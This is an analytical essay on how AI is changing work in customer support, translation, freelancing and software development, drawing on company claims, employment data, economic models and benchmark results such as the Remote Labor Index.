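Taobao's chats last under eight minutes on average, and agents sometimes have to wait for a seller or for approval, which suggested replies do not speed up. The assistant probably helps most when the agent lacks knowledge, as in a 40-minute technical problem. Other tools save time by reducing the number of steps an agent has to click through. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), an adviser at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to spend 10 minutes going through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now types a request instead.

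Support agents seem to have largely skipped the stage translators went through, in which their main job was editing machine output. Taobao's agents sent a suggestion unchanged about three times as often as they edited one. Making an agent approve every AI reply would probably save little time, because the agent has to read the conversation to judge the reply, and by then could often have written it.

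When agents resolve 15 per cent more contacts per hour, a company with a fixed number of contacts needs 13 per cent fewer agent hours. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts staff turnover in US contact centres at 30 to 45 per cent a year, so a company could make that cut in about three to five months by not replacing people who leave, with no layoffs for the news to report. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their study cannot show what happened to employment.

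### What companies announced and what their headcount shows

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service and that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna nevertheless claimed in November 2025 that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports this claim and quotes the analyst Kate Leggett's criticism that Klarna had "overpivoted on their AI strategy."

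The claim of 853 agents does not mean that 853 people lost their jobs. Chum (2026), a Polish article titled *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna laid off 700 employees"), treats the earlier figure of 700 as layoffs. But Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* reports that the company went from 5,527 employees in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025 through a hiring freeze and natural departures. Those figures cover the whole company, including marketing and engineering, but leave out most of the people the assistant would have replaced, because most of Klarna's support staff worked for outsourcing companies.

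The saving is also hard to interpret. Dividing $60 million by 853 agents gives about $70,000 each, roughly twice the average annual pay of a US call-centre worker. The total may cover more than one year, or more than wages. If Klarna calculated the 853 from the number of conversations and an average handling time, that figure would also be too high, because the assistant presumably gets the easier conversations.

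Marc Benioff, chief executive of the customer management software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer service roles because "I need less heads." Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reports this in Fortune. Salesforce sells Agentforce, an AI system that answers customers, so the cuts also advertised its product.

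Salesforce's 2026 job cuts are much weaker evidence about support. *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the June round included the Agentforce team. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) notes that the official filings for the August round do not mention AI, although Benioff credits it. The company's investment is clearer evidence of where it expects support to go. In June, Salesforce (2026) agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly Intercom, whose AI agent handles customers' queries from start to finish by chat, email and phone.

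In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised, admitting that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the roles. Both claims about call numbers may have been right, since a bot can answer thousands of calls while the total grows.

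By 2026 the biggest outsourcing companies were planning large savings from AI. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the call-centre operator TP wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and that the chief executive of its competitor TaskUs thinks AI agents could lower the cost of support by 25 to 50 per cent. In July, Bloomberg described Microsoft, Uber and other large companies shifting support work to AI, according to Moneycontrol (2026), and Lenta.ru (2026) reported that thousands of layoffs were already under way. These are still mostly plans and company statements, so employment figures are a better test of AI's effect.

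### Jobs in the United States and abroad

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7 per cent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in the latest official figures available to Contact Center Pipeline in April 2026. Its article suggests that the true fall is nearer 10 per cent, but this is a consultants' judgement. The article also forecasts that employers will fill more than 750,000 vacancies a year because so many agents leave. Job advertisements can therefore remain plentiful while the occupation shrinks, although Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* notes that younger support workers have fared worse than older ones.

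Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data, finds that in October 2026 worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after 62 quarters without such a fall, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs, but after ChatGPT's launch they stalled or fell while other office jobs kept growing. A general slowdown is therefore an unlikely explanation, though companies may also have been undoing pandemic hiring.

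Employment in the Philippines, the largest centre for outsourced calls, seems to contradict this. In Rogelberg's Fortune article, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, says call-centre employment there rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled to 2 million. He attributes this to the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something as it becomes cheaper. In the terms used earlier, he thinks the productivity effect exceeds the displacement effect.

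Slok's figure comes from the industry association IBPAP and seems to include back-office and IT work as well as calls. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* puts the whole industry at 1.90 million jobs in 2025. Employment growth has slowed from 8.2 per cent in 2023 to 4.4 per cent in 2025 and an expected 3.6 per cent in 2026, and IBPAP has cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million jobs to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. Revenue growth has also slowed, from 9.2 to about 5 per cent, so weaker demand for outsourcing explains much of the change.

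Some Philippine job losses may not show up in headcounts. Employers can put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without formally dismissing them. Nearshore Americas reports allegations that the American outsourcing company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers after a client, Verizon, ended its contract.

Employment in the Philippines can grow while the world total shrinks if companies move calls there from richer countries. Filipino agents earn between $243 and $1,948 a month, compared with about $2,866 for the average American agent, according to Rogelberg's article. Suggested replies may encourage the move, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant improved agents' English, particularly outside the United States. Revelio's worldwide total is falling, which is evidence against Slok's argument that cheaper support leads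 companies to buy enough more of it to offset automation.

For India, Slok cites only the national unemployment rate, which fell from about 7 per cent in 2021 to 6 per cent in July 2026. A national rate is a poor measure of one industry, and 2021 was a pandemic year, so Slok's figures don't show whether Indian call centres are gaining or losing staff.

### The calls that are left

Whitehead (2026), in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*, reports that outsourcing companies in South Africa say AI is taking the routine calls and leaving agents with harder problems that take longer. This would be expected if chatbots settle the easy contacts first, but the claim comes from managers, who have an interest in presenting the change as an upgrade. Ponce, an outsourcing worker, instead told Hiru News that when his company's AI assistant solves a customer's problem,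 agents are left "with no tasks to work on."

Harder calls could make agents more valuable, and suggested replies may help agents resolve them. At the software company, the assistant raised productivity most on relatively rare problems, probably because agents already knew how to handle the common ones. But the gains in speed went to novices, so a company could also use the assistant to give hard calls to lower-paid staff.

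Few agents seem to move into better jobs. Revelio Labs finds that 10.8 per cent of call-centre workers in middle-income countries who change occupation move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

### Setbacks or a lasting floor

The reversals could mean that companies automated too early and will try again with better software, or that customers will always need people for some contacts. Klarna's history favours the first explanation. Six months after Siemiatkowski said the company was recruiting people, he said the assistant's workload had grown beyond the equivalent of 700 agents it had started with. Computer Weekly reports that Klarna's total workforce had fallen below 3,000. The company had added a way to reach a person but kept the automation.

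The Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision because it had misjudged how many calls its staff would still have to take and a union challenged it, so the reversal is weaker evidence of AI's limits than it may seem. An employer without a union, or one that left posts unfilled, could have made the same mistake without anyone noticing.

There is some evidence that the need for human agents has a floor. Klarna found that it needed experts for complicated cases, and a customer who suspects fraud on an account may insist on a person even if the software could handle the problem. But most support has no equivalent of the rules that protect court interpreters, so the floor depends on what customers will tolerate and what companies will pay for. If it exists, escalations per thousand customers should stop falling even as the models improve, without a rise in repeat contacts or in customers who leave.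 Companies that announce how many agents their AI replaces seldom publish those figures.

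## When better AI stops raising demand for workers

Suggested replies made support agents faster, while chatbots took customer contacts away from them. Both effects come from the same improvements in AI, so a forecaster has to work out which is stronger and whether that changes as AI improves. In *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong argue that AI helps the workers in an occupation until its ability reaches an inflection point, after which further improvement reduces their volume of work and profit.

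### A model with a turning point

The model describes a market in which n freelancers sell the same service. Each decides how many jobs to take on, knowing that the price falls as the group takes on more. Economists call this Cournot competition.

Let *a* be the share of a job's tasks that AI can complete, from 0 to 1. A job that costs the freelancer *c* without AI costs (1 − *a*)*c* with it, so at *a* = 0.25 the freelancer bears three-quarters of the old cost. This reduction in cost is the productivity effect.

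The price of a job is S(*a*) − bQ, where Q is the total number of jobs the freelancers do and b is how much each extra job lowers the price. S(*a*), which Qiao and colleagues call the market potential, is the most that any client would pay. It falls as *a* rises because more clients use AI instead of hiring someone (the displacement effect).

Each freelancer adds jobs until one more would lower the price of the others by as much as it earns. When all n of them do this, each one does

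q = (S(*a*) − (1 − *a*)c) / (b(n + 1))

jobs and makes a profit of bq². AI affects only the top of the fraction. Better AI therefore gives each freelancer more work and more profit if it lowers the cost of a job by more than it lowers S, and less of both if it lowers S by more. The inflection point is where the slope of S equals −c.

Suppose S(*a*) = 100 − 60*a*² and c = 40, with nine freelancers and b = 1. For the last column of the table, suppose also that the freelancer's time is the only cost of a job.

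| Share of tasks AI does (*a*) | Cost per job | S(*a*) | S(*a*) minus cost | Jobs per freelancer | Price per job | Working time (no AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 6 | 46 | 100 |
| 1/3 | 26.7 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 74 |
| 2/3 | 13.3 | 73.3 | 60 | 6 | 19.3 | 33 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The slope of S is −120*a*, which equals −40 when *a* is 1/3. Up to that point, every improvement in AI brings the freelancers more jobs. Between 1/3 and 2/3, every improvement reduces the number of jobs they get, but they still have more than before AI. If surveyed, they would say AI had helped them for some time after their work had started to shrink.

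Working time falls from the start and is already down by a quarter at the inflection point. Freelancers who finish more jobs in fewer hours are better off, but an employer who pays by the hour would need fewer workers. So even if AI has not reached the inflection point for software development, companies could already need fewer developers.

### The test on a freelance platform

Qiao and colleagues tested the idea on a large freelance platform. They used difference-in-differences to compare the period from May to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, with January to October 2023. They used construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could barely do, as the comparison group, and matched freelancers in each market with designers of similar experience, prices and ratings.

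Translators' jobs fell by 9.0 per cent and their earnings by 29.7 per cent, while web developers' jobs rose by 6.4 per cent and their earnings by 66.5 per cent. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT had passed the inflection point for translation but not for web development.

The directions are plausible, but the sizes are probably wrong. The same method estimates that marketing freelancers' earnings more than tripled within ten months, which is hard to believe. The likely cause is how the calculation treats months without work, which were most of the months in the data. The researchers took logarithms of jobs and earnings, and zero has no logarithm, so they must have added a small number first. The usual choice is one, which gives a month with a single $600 job a value of 6.4 and a month with no work a value of 0. A modest rise in the number of months with any work then looks like a huge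 rise in earnings.

The same step makes changes in the number of jobs look smaller. Translators averaged 0.43 jobs a month, and the reported fall of 9 per cent could correspond to about 0.14 fewer jobs a month, a fall of roughly 30 per cent.

The published figures also conflict with the model, in which the price per job falls whenever AI improves, as in the table. The figures imply that web developers earned over 50% more per job. The treatment of zeros may explain this too.

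For 11 other markets, Qiao and colleagues also counted all the jobs that freelancers won each week, which largely avoids the problem. The total fell by 24 per cent in business writing and by 18 per cent in language tutoring and interpreting. It rose in the other nine, with increases ranging from 6 per cent in marketing to 29 per cent in project management. They could not do the same count for translation and web development because the platform limits data collection.

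Construction designers may be a poor comparison group. Photographers had the largest gain in jobs of all 13 markets, although ChatGPT could not take photographs. Construction is sensitive to interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, so designers may have lost work for reasons unrelated to AI, making other markets look stronger by comparison. The groups moved together before ChatGPT's release, but that does not rule out a separate slump in 2023. If there was one, translators lost more than the estimates suggest, and web developers may have gained little or nothing.

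Research on other data found falling demand for programming. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied every job post, bid and transaction on a leading freelance platform from September 2021 to August 2023. Demand fell in the parts of the market most exposed to ChatGPT, including programming. Demirci and colleagues, in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, found that posts for writing and coding work fell by 21 per cent relative to posts for more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. So it is uncertain whether freelance developers were gaining from AI in 2023.

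Liu and colleagues also found that freelancers from other fields moved into programming, because ChatGPT helped them write code and programming jobs paid more, $345 on average against $239. Bids per job rose. The model leaves out this movement because it keeps the number of freelancers fixed. In the worked example, nine freelancers at the inflection point do 6.7 jobs each. If one more joins them, each does 6.1, barely more than the 6 each did before AI.

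### Whether a market can recover

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT, and Qiao and colleagues estimated its additional effect on each market. In information security, financial planning, online community management and contract law, ChatGPT had a positive effect and GPT-4 a negative one. They conclude that AI crossed the inflection point in these four markets.

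The sum of the two effects is positive in all four markets, so GPT-4 did not turn the gains into losses. In information security, for example, the logarithm of jobs rose by 0.106 after ChatGPT and fell by 0.064 after GPT-4. This would match the part of the worked example between 1/3 and 2/3, where improvements hurt freelancers but leave them still better off overall. The evidence is weak because only two of the four declines are statistically distinguishable from zero, and only at the lenient 10 per cent level. Web developers gained almost nothing more from GPT-4.

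ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also released too close together to separate their effects cleanly. The estimated loss of translation jobs grew by about three-quarters between January and September 2023. Clients may have been responding to GPT-4 or still finding out what the first ChatGPT could do.

Qiao and colleagues make the stronger claim that once AI passes an occupation's inflection point, its workers never benefit from better AI again unless regulation or safety rules force a major downgrade. Their evidence is that no market lost work after ChatGPT and then gained from GPT-4. But only three of the 13 markets lost work after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 had been equally likely to help or hurt each of them, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that none gained.

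In the model, the claim follows from assuming that S is concave, meaning that it falls ever faster as AI improves. The researchers give sensible reasons for this assumption. Clients recommend AI to each other and share what they learn, and companies build specialised software once AI is good enough. However, these are better reasons to expect adoption to speed up early on than to keep speeding up. Adoption often slows at the end, when the remaining customers have good reasons to refuse. In translation, these customers include courts that require an expert's signature.

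Suppose that S follows the worked example until AI does 80 per cent of the tasks, and that the remaining clients then insist on a person. S stays at 61.6 while costs keep falling. S minus cost determines each freelancer's volume. It is 53.6 when AI does 80 per cent of the tasks and rises to 61.6 as *a* approaches 1, slightly more than the 60 before AI. The remaining specialists could then benefit from better AI again, although the price of each job would be very low.

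The model also assumes that every occupation has an inflection point. If S were 100 − 15*a*², S minus cost would keep rising, from 60 to 85. Qiao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that S eventually falls faster than cost. That is reasonable if clients stop hiring people once AI can do everything, but it means the researchers assumed, rather than found in the data, that every occupation goes through both phases. They also concede that the model makes no quantitative predictions, so developers can't use it to estimate how close they are to their own inflection point.

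Later evidence fits the second phase fairly well. Online translation projects, call-centre employment and illustration's share of Upwork posts all fell, and none seems to have recovered, though three or four years is a short time to judge by.

The first phase has less support. Customer support agents became more productive, but it isn't clear that companies wanted more of them as a result. Clients may also cut back before AI can do the work. A Bangladeshi freelancer interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* said that clients offered her less on the grounds that "I can do this with AI, too." The clients' belief about AI lowered their offers, whether or not it was true.

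### How much more customers buy

The model counts jobs per freelancer. The number of people in a profession depends more on total hours of work, which depend on the price elasticity of demand.

Suppose that AI doubles output per hour and competition halves the price. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, customers buy 2^ε times as much, and hours worked change by a factor of 2^ε/2. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 1.41 times as much, and hours fall to 0.71 times the original. At 1, they buy twice as much, and hours do not change. At 1.5, they buy 2.83 times as much, and hours rise to 1.41 times the original.

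This assumes that customers get the whole saving. If output per hour doubles but the price falls by only 20 per cent, customers with a price elasticity of 1.5 buy 1.4 times as much, and hours worked fall by 30 per cent. A translation agency that keeps much of the saving can therefore reduce translators' hours even when its clients respond strongly to price.

The best-known historical evidence on how elasticity changes comes from the economist James Bessen. His *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) describes how output per hour in American cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. Steel and car manufacturing also added workers for decades while productivity rose quickly. Later, all three industries cut jobs. Cotton and synthetic weaving employed over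 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain some of the loss, especially after the mid-1990s.

Bessen estimates that the price elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. He calls these estimates very rough, but the declines are so large that more precise figures would hardly change the conclusion.

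Bessen's explanation in *Automation and jobs* is that people buy a product for its most valuable uses first. He writes that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothing, so when cloth became cheaper, people bought much more of it. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and further price cuts raised sales only a little.

A simple demand curve is enough to produce this rise and fall. Suppose that customers buy 5 units at a price of 30, 37 units at a price of 10 and 82 units at a price of 2. Total spending is then about 150, 370 and 160. In a competitive market where the price just covers wages, total spending divided by the wage gives the hours worked, so employment more than doubles as the price falls to 10 and then falls by more than half. This can happen even if the customers and the rate of automation stay the same. Bessen shows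 that it also happens with several common distributions of customers' preferences, as long as the price starts high enough.

Productivity growth determines how quickly an industry passes through this cycle. Cotton workers' output per hour grew by about 3 per cent a year between 1820 and 1900. At that pace they would have needed about 17 years to match the 66 per cent gain Terribile found in post-editing. If AI raises productivity much faster than looms did, a profession could go from growth to decline within a few years.

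In Bessen's theory, jobs disappear when customers have enough of the product, while in the model of Qiao and colleagues they disappear when clients start getting it from a machine. A backlog of software that companies want but can't afford is therefore good for developers' job prospects in Bessen's theory, but in the other model those companies might have AI write the software without hiring anyone.

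Bessen accepts that elasticity stops mattering when machines replace people completely, because there is no longer any demand for workers to increase. He thought such cases were rare. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, he attributes the disappearance of only one, elevator operators, largely to automation. He also expected most automation to be partial for another ten or twenty years, because AI in 2019 failed badly at many tasks people do. AI has advanced much faster than he expected.

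### Translation as prices fell

Translation should be a good test of demand elasticity because its price has fallen a long way, but nobody seems to have published a long series comparing the price of professional translation with the number of words clients buy. The available figures suggest that people want much more translation when it is cheaper, but don't buy enough extra work from translators to make up for the lower prices.

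The use of Google Translate shows that demand for translation is enormous when it is free, but very little of that demand reaches translators. The number of American translators and interpreters grew between 2008 and 2018, which could mean that demand for their work was elastic at the time, but globalisation explains much of the growth.

China's recent figures are closer to a test, because the value of the translation industry's output fell in 2025 after agencies had cut their rates. If a lower price brings in less money and nothing else has changed, the elasticity of demand is below 1. But the output figure leaves out companies that sell AI translation, and a weak economy may also have reduced spending.

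TransPerfect's growth is more encouraging, and so is Lommel's remark that many clients spent their savings on more translation. But clients may well spend as much on language services as before while less of the money goes to translators.

### Measuring how much AI can do

Forecasting with the model of Qiao and colleagues requires an estimate of *a*, the share of tasks that AI can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough substitute. Its test consists of 240 complete projects, mostly past jobs by freelancers, in fields such as product design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

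An AI agent receives the brief and files the professional worked from. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Some agents delivered corrupt files, or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, put GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent. In November 2026, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

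The index counts whole projects, and one bad task can ruin a project, so it does not measure *a* directly. If a project consists of ten tasks and AI completes each with probability *a*, independently of the others, a success rate of 2.5 per cent means that *a* is about 0.69, and 41.3 per cent means that it is about 0.92. A steady improvement on individual tasks can produce a sudden jump in finished projects. In October 2025 AI could probably help with many parts of these projects but almost never completed one.

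When AI can complete a whole project, the client can do without the freelancer, so the index is a better guide to the displacement effect than to how much time AI saves workers. Mazeika and colleagues measure the possible saving as "autoflation", the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects if clients use AI wherever its work is good enough and cheaper than a professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects but only 1.2 per cent of their value, because it succeeded mostly on cheap ones. If that ratio held at a completion rate of 41.3 per cent, the completed projects would be worth about a fifth of the total, and clients could save no more than that. Their share may be higher, since better agents have probably begun to complete more expensive projects.

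The index also leaves out work that matters a lot in software and research. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that need teamwork or contact with the client. They also excluded back-end development, which builds the software that runs on servers, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their web platform. The index does not cover research into unanswered questions either, because every project needs a finished example for comparison.

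In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, an organisation that researches AI. None of them, including Fable 5.2, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A model that often matches a freelancer on a well-specified project may still not be good enough to do an employee's job.

The speed of the rise is more informative than whether 41.3 per cent is past the inflection point of one-third in the worked example, because the numbers in that example are invented and the index measures something else. If the success rate on whole projects can rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months, the period in which better AI brings freelancers more work could be shorter than the time it takes to train for the profession.

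## Which part of the job is automated and which workers lose first

The model of Qiao, Rui and Xiong counts how many of a job's tasks AI can do and treats every task alike. But AI can do the most skilled part of one job and the most tedious part of another. Workers in the two jobs may then fare very differently, even if AI does half the tasks in each.

### Translators and developers

In the Financial Times, O'Connor and Burn-Murdoch contrast translators with software developers. Experienced developers now write little code by hand and spend more time coordinating teams and AI agents, keeping the whole system in view and applying their own taste. O'Connor thinks this has made the job more human in some ways. The opposite has happened to translators who work through agencies, who used to work out how to express a sentence's meaning in another language and now correct a machine's attempt. Burn-Murdoch's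 explanation is that AI took over the routine part of a developer's job, typing code, but the creative part of a translator's, deciding how to convey meaning.

The translators O'Connor interviewed complain as much about the work itself as about the rate cuts of 50 and 70 per cent described earlier. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, says a proper check means questioning both texts at once. He calls it "two or three times harder than pure translation work", at half the pay. Another translator describes rushing to keep up her hourly earnings while worrying about letting an error through. Čermoch, the Czech subtitler, says the job has lost everything he loved about it. Burn-Murdoch says translators have also lost status, and compares them to nineteenth-century stocking-makers, whose products machines replaced with cheaper and often worse ones.

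Burn-Murdoch concludes from these accounts that reviewing a draft is both slower and harder than translating. Terribile's timings show that reviewing is faster for most languages, so the claim about speed is probably wrong in general. The claim about strain is more believable. Reviewing can be both faster and harder, because a lower rate per word gives translators a reason to hurry. The evidence on developers is thinner, and it concerns experienced people who still have jobs, who are the most likely to be pleased with the change.

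Part of the contrast between translators and developers may also come from how their work is organised. An agency sends a freelance translator a finished text, after the client has decided what to write and for whom. Once a machine produces the draft, she has no larger part of the job to move into. A salaried developer usually has some say in what the software should do. If this is right, freelance developers who write code to someone else's specification are more likely than salaried developers to fare as translators have.

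### Expert and simple tasks

*Expertise* (2025), by the MIT economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, offers a more general theory of the difference. It treats every occupation as a bundle of tasks that require different amounts of expertise. Each worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't, and can do every task at or below their level of expertise but none above it.

Automation changes who can do a job as well as how much work there is. If machines do the most expert tasks, less skilled people can do the rest, so more of them enter and pay falls. If machines do the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. The same task can be simple in one occupation and expert in another. Proofreading, for example, is a minor chore for a professor but a skilled task for an editorial assistant.

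The main examples are two American clerical occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost tasks such as filing and basic arithmetic and kept the harder work of reconciling accounts and solving problems. Their average real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the calculations and record-keeping that had required training and were left with counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

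Both examples have other possible explanations. If lower pay alone had caused the growth in inventory clerks, a 13 per cent fall in wages would have led employers to hire 175 per cent more of them, an elasticity of about 7. That is hard to believe, and the growth of online retail, which needs large warehouses, must explain much of the rise. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each could do more and companies needed only so much bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson accept that this is plausible, but they exclude it from their model by assuming that the price elasticity of demand is above 1.

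Data on 303 occupations over the same period give the theory broader support. To measure expertise without judging each task by hand, the researchers counted a task as expert if its wording in official job descriptions included rare words from a particular field. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), an essay for general readers, reports that when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18 per cent and its employment tended to fall. Occupations that lost tasks also lost workers, whether the tasks were expert or simple.

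### The theory and the early professions

Drafting was the translator's expert task, so the theory predicts that automating it will lower pay and increase the number of translators. Pay has fallen, but so has the number of American translators, and Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that Google Translate had already slowed growth in that number. China's figures fit the theory somewhat better, since the number of people doing some translation rose slightly in 2025 while the industry's output fell.

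The likely problem is the assumption about demand. Cheaper post-editing brings in more post-editors only if clients want much more of it, and many clients are satisfied with the raw machine output. It is also not clear that checking takes less expertise than translating, because a checker has to catch mistakes that read fluently. But people now need less skill to get hired. Under the theory's assumptions, people without the expertise for a task are kept out, but a client who can't read the translation can't tell a careful check from a careless one.

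Medical transcription shows the same split. Speech recognition took over the skilled listening and typing, and transcriptionists' real pay fell, as the theory predicts. But so did their number, because doctors took over much of the remaining work. Illustration mostly falls outside the theory, because a client who generates a picture leaves the illustrator with no tasks.

Automation affects customer support in two opposing ways. Chatbots take the simple contacts, which should leave fewer, better-paid agents, as happened with accounting clerks. Suggested replies give new agents the knowledge of experienced ones, which should open the job to more people at lower pay, as happened with inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson suspect that neither arrangement will last. They suggest that customer service may be following chess, where a person working with a computer could briefly beat either one alone,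 until the programs became so strong that the human partner no longer helped.

The theory's predictions for software depend on seniority. Senior engineers lose routine debugging and the writing of standard code, so their pay should rise. Junior engineers lose the basic programming that got them hired, so the theory predicts lower pay for them and possibly more jobs, as people with less technical skill but a clear idea of what they want to build enter the field.

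Burn-Murdoch leaves open whether translators are a special case, as he finds it hard to think of a job that more closely resembles how large language models work. The point has some merit, but the difference from translation would protect developers only while AI remains much better at writing code than at deciding what to write. An AI agent that completes a freelance project from a client's brief already makes some of those decisions.

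Automation can also take over different parts of the same job at different times. At Amazon, software first took over the thinking in warehouse jobs and left people with the physical work. Robots are now taking over that too, and the jobs that remain may be fewer, more technical and better paid. The order could be reversed for developers. AI took over the typing first, and if it takes over design next, experienced developers will face what translators face now.

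### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on who loses first comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which follows the payroll records of several million American employees up to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up and divides them into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are both in the most exposed group.

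Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. For every 100 young workers at the start, that leaves 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others, so employment in the exposed jobs is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10 per cent.

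Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but few young workers lost a job they already had. Separations, which include resignations and dismissals, became rarer for them in both exposed and unexposed jobs. Layoff figures therefore don't show most of AI's effect. Total employment figures don't either, because workers under 26 are less than a tenth of the sample.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but showed no similar decline where people mostly work through tasks with it. They classified the occupations using records of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a graduate brings to a first job, and complements what people learn from experience.

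Base pay hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with the expertise theory. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be removing expert and simple tasks at once, with opposite effects on pay, or that wages are slow to adjust. For a time after ChatGPT's release, young software developers' pay rose faster than older developers' pay, possibly because companies cut back most on their lowest-paid hires. So far, junior developers have lost jobs but not pay, the reverse of what Autor and Thompson expected.

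The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimated shortfall in the most exposed group halved, from 18 to 9 percentage points. That adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect if AI replaces exactly what graduates learn. A large government survey shows a gap of about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. But the two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, which employ many developers, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. The causes are also disputed. The Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* attributes the gap to the sharp rise in interest rates, although the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

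Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed 9.4 million American job postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and scored how many of the tasks in each one AI could speed up. From late 2023 employers moved away from exposed work. Advertising fewer of the exposed jobs accounted for 52 per cent of the change, rewriting the tasks within jobs they still advertised accounted for 39 per cent, and the rest was due to both together. Senior postings shifted earlier than junior ones, which complicates the picture of AI hitting juniors first.

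This is compatible with the payroll data, because a drop in vacancies hurts graduates looking for work but not senior employees who already have jobs. Graduates who do find junior work may also be given different tasks from the ones they trained for, so a count of junior jobs may understate how much the first years of a career have changed.

### France and Canada

The evidence from France is partly similar. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from DG Trésor, the French Treasury, warns that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment because too little time has passed and few companies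 have adopted AI extensively.

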